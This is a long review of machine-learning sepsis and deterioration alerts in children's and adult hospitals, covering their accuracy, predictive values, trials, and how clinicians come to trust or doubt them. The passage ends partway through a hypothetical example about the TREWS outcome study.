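The test data came from the same five health systems as the training data, so the models could perform worse elsewhere. One of the main inputs is the triage category, which a nurse assigns on arrival, partly by judgement. *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids*, a review on Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for paediatricians, reports that the models did about as well without it. The review also points out that an oxygen reading may be missing because nobody saw any trouble with the child's breathing. The models would lose that clue in a hospital that measures every child's oxygen.

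Screening only children with a suspected infection raises the prevalence of sepsis in the screened group, but apparently not by enough to produce a good positive predictive value (PPV). The Hospitalist's *Comparing Screening Tools for Predicting Sepsis Among Children* summarises a test of three tools on more than 47,000 such children in one emergency department. All three had a poor PPV. The most sensitive tool gave a median warning of 1.9 hours before the child met the Phoenix sepsis criteria.

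### A vendor's model before and after launch

The PECARN study used old records, so no nurse or doctor responded to its alerts. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) followed a commercial model in live use at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When the score crossed the threshold, a pop-up interrupted the nurse and prompted staff to call a huddle, a short meeting about the patient.

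The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the hospital's threshold and when alerts fired. They suggest that differences in workflow, record-keeping and patients make a vendor's figures hard to reproduce. Even if the model had matched PECARN's likelihood ratio of 4.67, its positive predictive value would have been only about 1.6% in these departments.

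The researchers compared children with sepsis before and after the launch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Mean time to first antibiotic | 112 min | 102 min |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 646 (87%) | 941 (84%) |
| Days free of intensive care | 6 | 5 |

The ten-minute gain for antibiotics is borderline (P = .05), with a confidence interval from 19.1 minutes faster to 0.1 minutes slower. The time to the first fluid bolus, a rapid infusion to support the circulation, fell by 16.7 minutes (P = .03). None of the changes in the last three rows was statistically significant, and the last was a slight worsening, with fewer days outside intensive care.

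A before-and-after comparison can't show that the alert caused any of this. The study ran from January 2021 to April 2024, and new training, more staff or a different mix of infections as the pandemic receded could have produced the same changes. If treatment was already getting faster each year, the later period would have looked better even without the alert. Because each alert led to a huddle, the study also can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the huddle.

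The group of children with sepsis may also have changed. The recorded rate of sepsis rose by 22%. More children may have had it, or the alert may have led doctors to order more tests and find milder cases they would previously have missed. Adding mild cases lowers the death rate among these children even if no child does better. Deaths among children with sepsis fell only slightly relative to all visits, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000. Milder cases could therefore explain most of the apparent fall in mortality.

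### A trial with a control group

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested a machine-learning alert for septic shock in four emergency departments of Children's Hospital Colorado. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all four departments started without the alert and switched it on one after another in random order. Comparing departments with and without the alert during the same weeks makes a bad flu season or a gradual improvement in care less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the alert.

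Over 50 weeks and 200,354 visits, 1,331 children had suspected sepsis and met the criteria for the analysis. With the alert, 39.0% received both antibiotics and a fluid bolus within an hour of suspicion, compared with 38.9% without it. Children did not receive antibiotics sooner with the alert, and septic shock with low blood pressure was no less common.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect: the confidence interval for the treatment rate with the alert ran from about 28% to 54%. Still, the trial makes the vendor study's gains seem less certain, because that study had no control group and its departments could have improved for other reasons.

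The two health systems may also have differed in how much they could improve. In an interview for CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), two of the trial's investigators say the Colorado departments had strong triage and had run a sepsis improvement programme for ten years. Staff there may already have spotted most of the children the alert flagged. The investigators think an alert could help more in hospitals without those advantages, but the trial did not test this.

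Staff nevertheless liked the alert and found it unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial. According to the investigators, clinicians saw it as a safety net that might prevent a disastrous miss. A trial of this size could not have detected such a rare benefit. The alert also fired infrequently, so its reception is a poor guide to how staff would respond to 39 alerts a day.

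### Two levels of warning at Lurie Children's

Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago dealt with the low prevalence of sepsis by giving its ward model two thresholds. About 1.4% of the 55,980 stays its developers used involved sepsis, nearly four times the rate in the PECARN emergency visits. The model uses 13 inputs from the medical record and had an AUROC of 0.96 in a silent test during 2019.

The lower threshold, called "Aware", caught every case in that test. It also flags many children without sepsis, but these false alarms add little work because the signal is quiet and only keeps staff watchful. The higher threshold, "Alert", interrupts staff and prompts them to assess the child at the bedside. Its PPV was 14%, so staff would go to the bedside about seven times for each true case.

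Lurie's PPV of 14% is higher than PECARN's 1.7% partly because sepsis was more common among Lurie's patients. The prevalence and PPV imply a likelihood ratio of about 11 for the Alert level, which would give a PPV of only 4% in an emergency department where 0.37% of children develop sepsis. Lurie's developers also defined sepsis differently, counting children whom doctors had treated for it, so the 14% partly reflects how well the model predicted doctors' decisions.

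The hospital introduced the alerts on its wards in 2020 and 2021. *Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Children* reports 264 alerts on 173 patients, a rate of 10 per 1,000 patient-days outside intensive care. On a full ward of 25 children, that is one alert every four days. If the PPV from the silent test held, such a ward would get a correct alert about once a month.

Staff completed the bedside huddle for 89% of the alerts. Providers at Johns Hopkins evaluated the same share of TREWS alerts, but a huddle is a stronger response because it brings people to the patient, while an evaluation takes a few clicks. The low alert rate probably helped, but the team also rehearsed the process in simulations, monitored completion every week and made changes in response to staff feedback. That work may have contributed as much to the result as the two thresholds did. The time between emergency transfers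 due to sepsis stayed within its usual variation.

### 29 interventions from 244 alerts

Staff acted on far fewer alerts in an older system that used fixed rules. Emmanuel and Torres (2018), in *The Impact of Automated Electronic Surveillance of Electronic Medical Records*, reviewed five months of alerts from the winter of 2015–16 at Nemours Children's Hospital in Orlando, Florida. Paramedics in a remote monitoring centre checked each alert and notified the child's doctor if it met set criteria. The researchers looked for a new test, treatment or transfer within two hours.

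| Alert | Alerts | Followed by an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| High early-warning score (PEWS) | 152 | 8 (5%) |
| Sepsis in a newborn | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Infection from a central line | 55 | 15 (27%) |
| Infection from a urinary catheter | 27 | 5 (19%) |
| All | 244 | 29 (12%) |

Emmanuel and Torres had expected the opposite pattern, because sepsis and deterioration can kill a child within hours. They attribute the result to doctors already knowing about the children's condition. Three-quarters of the PEWS alerts concerned children admitted with breathing problems, whom staff were watching closely and often already treating. The researchers excluded any treatment that began before the alert, so a doctor who had already started treatment counted as not having acted.

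The central-line alert avoided this. If a child was already on suitable antibiotics, the software reset the score to zero and nobody contacted the doctor. The remaining alerts flagged a treatment that a child might need but was not receiving, which is probably why more of them led to action.

The study doesn't show whether the alerts prompted the 29 interventions or merely came before them. It also didn't count cases where a doctor examined the child and decided that nothing needed to change. One in ten newborn sepsis alerts led to an intervention, a higher rate than for PEWS, although the study describes them as leading to proportionately fewer interventions than the other alerts. Ten alerts are too few to support much of a conclusion about newborns. The 12% figure is mainly of historical interest because the hospital's rules were simpler than the models that followed.

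### Newer models for deterioration

Deterioration on a children's ward is also uncommon, and the older scores produce many false alerts. In *Predicting transfers to intensive care in children using CEWT*, McCaffery, Carey and colleagues (2024) compared four tools on records from the University of Chicago's children's hospital. Three were fixed scores (Between the Flags, Bedside PEWS and the Children's Early Warning Tool, or CEWT), and the fourth, pCART, is a machine-learning model. The table gives results for 2018 and 2019 at each tool's lower threshold for calling a doctor. An alert counts as correct if the child was transferred to intensive care within the next 12 hours.

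| Tool | Observations above the threshold | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the Flags | 43% | 69% | 2% |
| Bedside PEWS | 36% | 82% | 3% |
| pCART | 17% | 64% | 5% |
| CEWT | 6% | 40% | 8% |

pCART ranked patients best, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.79, but CEWT had the highest PPV because its threshold was much stricter. That threshold also missed more transfers. Comparing the scores at the same sensitivity is fairer. At their higher thresholds, pCART and Bedside PEWS both had a sensitivity of 53%, and pCART crossed its threshold a fifth less often. This comparison still favours pCART somewhat, because its developers had trained it at the same hospital and the researchers had to leave some bedside signs out of the fixed scores.

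Some of the same researchers then built pCREST, a model for the whole hospital. It predicts whether a child will die, or need a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation, within 12 hours. Strutz, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Events Among Hospitalized Children*, trained it at two Chicago-area hospitals and tested it on 41,649 admissions at a third, in Wisconsin, where its AUROC was 0.86. At a sensitivity of 80%, pCREST would flag six patients per true case, compared with nine for pCART and 11 for Bedside PEWS.

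In *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe F-WIN, which they built at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to predict transfers from wards to intensive care up to 24 hours ahead. It averages seven models, each trained for a different interval before a transfer. A transfer counts only if the child gets seriously worse within the next 12 hours, so precautionary moves to a free bed don't count. The AUROC at 24 hours was 0.91 in patients from later years. A version with 62 inputs did about as well as the full one with 647, which matters to hospitals that record fewer details.

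The PPVs of these models depend heavily on how common the predicted event is.

| Model | Share with the event | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN, emergency visits | 0.37% | 4.7 | 1.7% |
| F-WIN, wards | 0.9% | 7.4 | 7% |
| Lurie "Alert" level, wards | 1.4% | about 11 | 14% |
| pCREST, whole hospital | 6.1% | about 3 | 17% |

Of the four models, pCREST has the highest PPV, although its alerts raise the odds of the predicted event the least. It was tested on a group that included children in intensive care, where the event was 16 times as common as sepsis was in the PECARN visits. A hospital that compared the models by PPV alone could mistake sicker patients for a better model. Comparing likelihood ratios doesn't show which model is best either, because the models predict different events at different sensitivities.

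F-WIN's PPV of 7% may also be an overestimate, because for each child who stayed out of intensive care, Tweedy and colleagues calculated a score at only one random moment. In use, the software would score each child repeatedly, which would probably lower the PPV. A stricter threshold, with a specificity of 95%, raises the PPV to 10% but lowers the sensitivity from 74% to 58%.

Neither study shows how staff would respond to the new scores, because the researchers applied both models to past records. A silent trial of F-WIN has since begun.

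In *P-WIN deployment* (2026), Tweedy and colleagues tested a sister model, P-WIN, in the Philadelphia hospital's intensive care unit. They ran it on live records for 90 days from January 2026 without showing its alerts to staff. The model predicted events such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation, and the researchers compared it with the unit's rule-based tool and with the staff's own judgement. Clinical teams met at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. each day and named the patients they thought were at high risk.

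| | P-WIN | Rule-based tool | Staff huddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events caught 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| PPV, per admission | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| PPV, per alert | 4% | 3% | 10% |

P-WIN caught about three times as many events as the staff huddles did. But the staff's warnings were right more than twice as often, even though the software could not repeat an alert within 12 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff, who could also name a child for reasons outside the study's definition, such as a risky removal of a breathing tube. They also had only two chances a day to name a child, while P-WIN produced a new score every 30 minutes.

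## What makes clinicians believe or doubt an alert?

Clinicians tend to believe an alert that matches what they see at the bedside, and they come to trust a system after its earlier alerts turn out to be right. They doubt alerts that are often false, add nothing to what they already know, or leave the next step unclear. These habits are sensible, but they can lead clinicians to dismiss a correct early warning because the patient still seems well, or to keep trusting a model after its accuracy has fallen.

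### Trust, credibility and adoption

Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the user's confidence in the system's advice and willingness to act on it. Perceived credibility is how likely a clinician thinks a particular alert is to be right. Adoption is behaviour, such as opening alerts and changing a patient's care because of them.

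A clinician can have one of these without the others. The doctor treating the 72-year-old man on the surgical ward may trust the system but doubt this alert, because the operation explains the patient's pulse. A nurse who trusts no alerts may still answer every one because hospital policy requires it. In Sandhu's *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), emergency doctors at Duke expressed limited trust in Sepsis Watch but said it had made them more vigilant about sepsis.

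How credible an alert should seem depends on the patient as well as the system. An alert as accurate as the average adult emergency model multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 5. If a doctor thought beforehand that a patient had a 2% chance of sepsis, the alert should raise her estimate to about 9%. If her estimate was already 30%, it should rise to about 68%. She is right to find the alert more credible for a patient who looks ill. Her estimate should usually rise by less than in these examples, because the alert partly reflects vital signs she has already considered.

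### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust in automation into three kinds.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. A nurse who dislikes automated advice may doubt a new sepsis alert before it has ever fired. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. In two of them, clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI agreed with its advice less often. In two others, such clinicians accepted advice more readily when told it came from a person. One study found that prior attitudes made no difference.

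Situational trust depends on the circumstances. One doctor whom Schwartz and colleagues interviewed expected to rely on a risk score when covering unfamiliar patients at night, but to barely look at it on their own ward. The patient's condition also matters. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% each for critically ill patients and emergency patients without a diagnosis.

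Darla and colleagues suggest testing a rollout that introduces AI tools for less urgent decisions first, so that staff can gain confidence in them. This might work for antibiotic selection, one of their examples, but it could backfire for sepsis alerts. Few stable patients have sepsis, so an alert limited to them would produce more false alarms for each true case, and staff could learn to distrust it. Five of the surveyed clinicians also worked through a hypothetical case of septic shock. They were more open to advice on complex decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure, than on routine first steps. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but clinicians may want help with hard decisions even when they would not trust AI with the sickest patients in general.

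Learned trust comes from experience with this system or similar ones. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that had used TREWS hospital-wide for at least six months. The hospital's previous alert followed fixed rules. One doctor called it "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test whenever she or a colleague opened the chart, even after a provider had ruled out sepsis. All 20 preferred TREWS. They may have liked it partly because the old alert was so bad, and clinicians at a hospital without such a predecessor might respond less favorably.

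### Agreement with the bedside picture

Clinicians judge an alert against their own view of the patient, and this is the point on which the interview studies agree most clearly. Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribers at two Mass General Brigham hospitals. All had access to CONCERN, a model that predicts deterioration from nurses' records, including the content of their notes and how often they measure vital signs. It marks each patient green, yellow or red. Clinicians trusted it more when the colour matched their own impression and less when it did not. One nurse said she would trust it less if a patient she was worried about showed green.

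In England, a senior emergency doctor told Lazzarino and colleagues about making a similar check, looking up which observations triggered an alert and whether they fit the patient's condition. In Weissman's *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), a study of 15 clinicians in Philadelphia, a nurse described a patient whose heart rate reaches 120 because he is getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks, a reason she can see but the software can't detect.

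Sometimes clinicians form their view without using the score. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* (2024), 12 clinicians assessed sepsis-like cases in a simulated health record that displayed a risk score. When discussing the first case, none of them mentioned the score until the interviewers asked about it. They had based their assessment on other data, so at that stage they neither believed nor doubted the score.

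Whether an alert agrees with the doctor is a poor test of an early warning, because an alert that always agreed would add no information. A useful alert will sometimes differ from the doctor's judgment, and it may fire before the patient shows visible signs of deterioration. A response nurse at Duke said that emergency doctors often declined to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although Sepsis Watch was meant to prompt action before they became unstable.

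To address this, the TREWS team used feedback from clinicians and the hospital's safety team and set the alert to fire only once there was a sign of organ dysfunction that staff could verify. Henry and colleagues think that this helped staff accept the alerts. Waiting for that sign also shortened the warning that a prediction could provide. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

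Clinicians can disagree with a score without losing trust in the system. Some CONCERN users treated the score as one piece of information among many, and they considered a wrong colour harmless because it only prompted them to look again. They might be less forgiving of an alert that interrupted them or started a treatment protocol.

### Experience, colleagues and local evidence

Few of the TREWS clinicians knew how the model worked, and some thought it checked readings against fixed limits, as the old alert had done. They used it anyway and learned what to expect by watching how it behaved with different patients. Many used it because a colleague or department head had recommended it.

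Stories about individual patients were also persuasive. One doctor told Schwartz and colleagues that hearing how a colleague had caught a deteriorating patient early with the alert's help would be very persuasive. Such a story shows that the alert can help, but not how many false alarms staff answered or how many patients it missed. A recommendation has the same limitation unless the person giving it has checked those figures.

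Clinicians also wanted evidence from patients like their own. An emergency doctor at the TREWS hospital wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and validate the model, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. A doctor interviewed about CONCERN said that a tool built on intensive care patients would be valid only in intensive care. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a senior cardiologist said that an AI system would first have to prove itself "in our patients and in our hospital". These doctors were concerned about population shift, and the variation in accuracy between hospitals justifies their concern.

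But many clinicians would struggle to assess the answer. Both doctors and nurses at Duke said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid. They depend on someone else to test the alert locally and report the results in terms they can use, such as how many of last month's alerts were right.

### A clear next step

Clinicians in Philadelphia found alerts unhelpful when they did not lead to an action. One described often clicking away a sepsis pop-up just to clear the screen. The pop-up showed vital signs and a question about whether the patient might have sepsis. Some CONCERN users wanted a rule that linked each score to an action, while others were content for a score to give them a reason to read the chart or visit the patient.

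Clinicians welcome a suggested action only if they remain free to reject it. Several TREWS users feared that regulators might use such systems to enforce standard care even when a clinician disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment. At Emory, Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts about the choice of intravenous fluid. Ten preferred a version with buttons to accept or reject the change over one in which the software had already changed the order. This shows that they wanted to make the decision themselves, but the comparison did not test whether they would prefer a pop-up or an icon for sepsis.

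Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Some were tired of the term, and one nurse thought that seeing it on every recommendation could cause distrust. Leaving it out might make an alert more acceptable, but it would also hide information clinicians need to judge the alert. The paired versions differed in other ways too, so the label may not explain the preference. Several of the researchers also work on the trial of the fluid alert that the mock-ups copied.

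### Why nurses at Duke trusted the alert more

Sandhu interviewed eight response-team nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after Sepsis Watch went live. The nurses thought the tool detected sepsis accurately, and better than NEWS, which they had used before. The doctors were more doubtful. One recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and said that many false alarms were flare-ups of chronic lung disease.

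The nurses and doctors had seen different evidence. The nurses worked with the scores for every emergency patient and later met some of the flagged patients in intensive care. The project team also gave them data on the programme's success. Doctors mostly encountered the system through phone calls that interrupted other work, often about patients they already suspected had an infection. Several doctors asked to hear about cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught.

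One doctor complained that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call about an hour later. This is plausible because Duke's definition of sepsis includes an order for a blood culture, so the model could have learned to treat the order as a strong sign of sepsis. The original Epic model similarly depended on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

Three of the eight nurses and one of the seven doctors had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, which may also explain why the nurses were more favourable. Profession alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Schwartz and colleagues found that nurses and prescribers who used CONCERN had largely similar views.

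### Are junior staff more open or easier to mislead?

Less experienced staff tend to value alerts more. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, surveyed staff who had received an alert from COMPOSER, the model that two San Diego emergency departments use. They received 114 responses, including 76 from doctors and 34 from nurses. Staff with up to five years' experience found the alert more useful than those with at least six years did (p = 0.016), and were more likely to expect sepsis after it (p = 0.021). Less experienced doctors were also more likely to say the alert had changed how they managed the patient (p = 0.048).

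These p-values don't show how large the differences by experience were, and the last one is borderline. The survey also found that 77% of respondents had a positive or neutral view of the alert's usefulness, which could mean that most were enthusiastic or that most were indifferent.

Alerts may be more useful to junior staff, because experienced doctors have often suspected sepsis already. Junior staff in England told Lazzarino and colleagues that alerts gave them the confidence to find out why a patient had triggered one and to call a senior colleague. Emergency doctors at Duke thought Sepsis Watch would help doctors in training more than themselves. They may have overestimated their own ability, though, as experienced staff can miss sepsis too.

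Junior staff could also be easier to mislead. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, six studies found that AI advice improved non-experts' performance more than experts', two found the reverse, and nine found similar gains for both groups. Two studies also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Less experienced staff may therefore benefit more from correct alerts but also be more likely to follow false ones.

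The San Diego survey did not compare responses to true and false alerts, so it can't show whether junior staff are only more open to alerts or also less able to recognize false ones. If they are only more open, they should act on more true alerts than their seniors without giving more unnecessary antibiotics after false ones. The risk of acting on a false alert also depends on the action it recommends. Calling a senior doctor takes a few minutes, and the senior doctor can correct the mistake before the patient receives any treatment.

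### Do explanations lead to justified trust?

Clinicians often ask for explanations. All 57 in the Emory survey rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. The TREWS users, however, did not think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. Unlike the TREWS users, 35 of the 57 Emory clinicians had never used AI in clinical practice. TREWS also displayed the factors behind each alert, so its users could check them against the patient without knowing how the model had combined them.

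Higher trust is an improvement only if clinicians follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A hypothetical hospital tries two kinds of explanation for 100 alerts, 30 of which are correct.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that staff act on | 21 | 24 | 24 |
| False alerts that staff act on | 21 | 28 | 14 |
| All alerts that staff act on | 42 | 52 | 38 |

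The persuasive explanation makes every alert more convincing, so staff act on more correct alerts and more false ones. The informative explanation helps staff tell the two apart, and they then act on fewer alerts in total. A hospital that measured only how often staff accept alerts would therefore wrongly choose the persuasive explanation.

The largest direct test, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), involved 457 clinicians in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Two cases came without AI predictions to establish a baseline. MDedge reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions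 came from standard models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

When clinicians saw standard AI predictions with explanations, their diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline without AI. With biased predictions, it was 11.3 points below, and explanations did not prevent the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, this happened even though the explanations showed the models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The 4.4-point gain doesn't measure the value of explanations alone, because the baseline included neither predictions nor explanations.

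The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that separated the effect of an AI prediction from that of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the prediction, and then with the explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

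The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. Jackson and colleagues counted how many studies found that explanations raised, lowered or did not change clinicians' performance, and did the same for trust or related attitudes.

| Outcome | Raised | No effect | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Lower trust was sometimes the right result. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, presumably because the explanation made the error easier to see. But in three other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. One of these three found the same effect for correct advice, which resembles the persuasive explanation in the table. Experiments that show only correct advice can't detect whether explanations lead clinicians to accept errors.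 *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this limitation.

Clinicians may also accept only part of the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians AI recommendations for treating sepsis in real patient cases. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but how closely they followed it varied. Besides ignoring or trusting the advice, they often "negotiated", following some parts and rejecting or delaying others. Doctors often disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so higher confidence does not show that the clinicians' trust was justified. A clinician could negotiate with an early-warning alert by repeating the lactate test and waiting an hour before deciding on antibiotics. The yes-or-no response that clinicians enter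 in TREWS would not capture that decision.

These results apply only loosely to early-warning alerts. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 29 used images or video, only three recruited nurses and only two took place in real clinical settings. A doctor can check a list of vital signs against the patient more easily than she can check why a model highlighted part of an X-ray. One CONCERN user recalled a patient whose score had turned yellow because staff were documenting frequently for reasons unrelated to deterioration. The dashboard shows the entries behind each score, which can help a clinician recognise that kind of false alarm. It would take a controlled test to show whether such lists make clinicians better at rejecting false sepsis alerts.

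### From population shift to disuse

If a model is used on patients unlike those it was developed on, it may send more false alarms, and staff may then find its alerts less credible and stop using them. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) describe most of this sequence in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. They warn that a change in patients can raise false-alert rates in some groups, and that false positives erode trust and make clinicians less responsive. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the low positive predictive value of existing models may contribute to mistrust. Both groups make these claims as background and did not measure the links.

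| Link | What researchers have measured | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Population shift leads to more false alarms | Models ranked patients less well in some hospitals and age groups; alerts rose by 43% in 24 hospitals early in the pandemic | How far the PPV of a live alert falls after a given shift |
| False alarms lower credibility | Incorrect advice lowered trust in an experiment; staff blame false alarms in surveys and interviews | How much staff's belief changes when a sepsis alert's PPV falls |
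| Lower credibility leads to less use | Clinicians with negative attitudes accepted less AI advice in some experiments | Whether staff who lose faith in a sepsis alert stop checking patients |

The first link has the best support, but it doesn't hold for every shift. A change in patients or equipment can lower the model's scores, so it misses more cases and may send fewer false alarms.

Evidence for the second link comes mostly from short experiments and from what staff say. A nurse in Weissman's study remembered an earlier sepsis alert as helpful for spotting slight trends. She thought the hospital had withdrawn it because it fired too often and was not always accurate. Her recollection fits the sequence, but she was not certain of the reason, and she said nothing to suggest that the patients had changed.

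The third link is the least certain because clinicians can distrust an alert and still respond to it. The Duke doctors, for example, took calls prompted by a system they doubted. Distrust might only make clinicians' checks slower or more superficial, which a log of clicks would not show.

Michigan's pause of its alerts during the COVID-19 surge comes closest to showing the whole sequence, but the nurses had complained about the number of alerts, and the researchers did not measure whether the nurses trusted them. The nurses could have believed every alert and still had too many to answer.

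None of the studies described here tracked the same clinicians' trust before and after a measured fall in an alert's accuracy. To test whether such a fall changes trust, researchers could measure a live alert's PPV and sensitivity each month, ask staff what share of alerts they think are right, and record how quickly staff assess flagged patients. If accuracy fell on some wards and held steady on others, they could see whether belief and behaviour changed only where accuracy had fallen.

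### When staff don't notice that a model has got worse

A fall in accuracy can reduce clinicians' trust only if they notice it, and each clinician sees few alerts. At the San Diego rate of 1.65 alerts a month, a nurse would receive about ten in six months. If the PPV halved from 30% to 15%, she would expect three of ten alerts to be correct before the change and one or two after it. But she would still have about an 18% chance of seeing three or more correct alerts, in which case her own experience might give her no reason for doubt.

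Missed cases are even harder to notice because no alert appears. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis in each of two periods, and new equipment lowers every patient's score in the second period.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| False alerts | 240 | 60 |
| PPV | 25% | 40% |
| Missed sepsis cases | 20 | 60 |

Staff would get fewer alerts, and a larger share of them would be right. They might trust the system more even though it now misses three times as many cases. This is most dangerous if they have also come to take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

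The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows that clinicians can follow a faulty model even when its explanations reveal the fault. Participants had only a few cases to learn that the model was unreliable, so the result doesn't show how long clinicians on a ward would keep making the same error. Clinicians are aware of the risk. In the Emory survey, 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI could harm patients, and several TREWS users worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves.

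Regular reports on the alert's accuracy could show clinicians when it declines. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians trusted an AI system more after seeing its performance figures. This helps only if the figures apply to the clinicians' own patients, since a high AUROC from the developers' hospital could raise trust in a model that performs badly locally. The reports should also include missed cases. At Duke, the nurses received data on the programme's success and the doctors asked for examples of cases it had caught, but neither would have revealed a fall in sensitivity.

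The software can also withhold a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from the data it was built on. Boussina and colleagues designed COMPOSER to label these cases indeterminate. This should prevent some false alarms, but staff must understand that "indeterminate" does not mean low risk and that someone still needs to check these patients for sepsis.

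## Does acting on alerts improve care?

Acting on alerts usually gets patients treated a little sooner, but whether it saves lives is less certain. Two large randomised trials, one of a fixed-rule alert and one of a model built on nurses' records, found fewer deaths where staff could see the alert. The best-known result for a machine-learning sepsis alert, an 18.7% lower death rate at Johns Hopkins hospitals, comes from a non-randomised study and may partly reflect which alerts providers chose to confirm.

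### Why accuracy is not enough

Clinicians have good reason to pay attention to an alert only if responding to it helps the patient. If a doctor keeps getting accurate alerts after she has ordered antibiotics, she can reasonably expect the next one to be of little use.

Before switching on the original Epic Sepsis Model in its emergency department, MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran it silently for nine months to check whether its alerts came before antibiotics were given. They did only 53.6% of the time (Tarabichi, 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*). The hospital took this as a reason to go ahead, since alerts could still lead to earlier treatment in about half of the cases.

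*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on the Epic model, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to fatigue and workload as well as to the model. Staff may also have learned that the alerts rarely added useful information, but the acknowledgement rate alone doesn't show which of these reasons explain it.

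### The TREWS outcome study

The outcome study of TREWS covers the same five Johns Hopkins hospitals as its adoption study. According to Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 adults with sepsis whom the alert had identified. In-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours.

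Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* describes the comparison group as patients whose alerts nobody evaluated in that time. Taj and colleagues describe it as patients whose alerts nobody confirmed, which also includes those whose alerts a provider had dismissed. The adoption study found that providers were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient was severely ill in general or lacked the typical signs of sepsis. Severely ill patients are more likely to die whatever happens to the alert, so the unconfirmed group may have had a higher risk of death from the start.

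To see how large this effect could be, suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert, and confirming the alert does not affect any patient's survival. Providers confirm 70% of the alerts when the sepsis is clear-cut, but only 40% when another serious illness obscures it.

| | Clear-cut sepsis | Sepsis with another serious illness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Risk of death | 10% | 20% | 14% |
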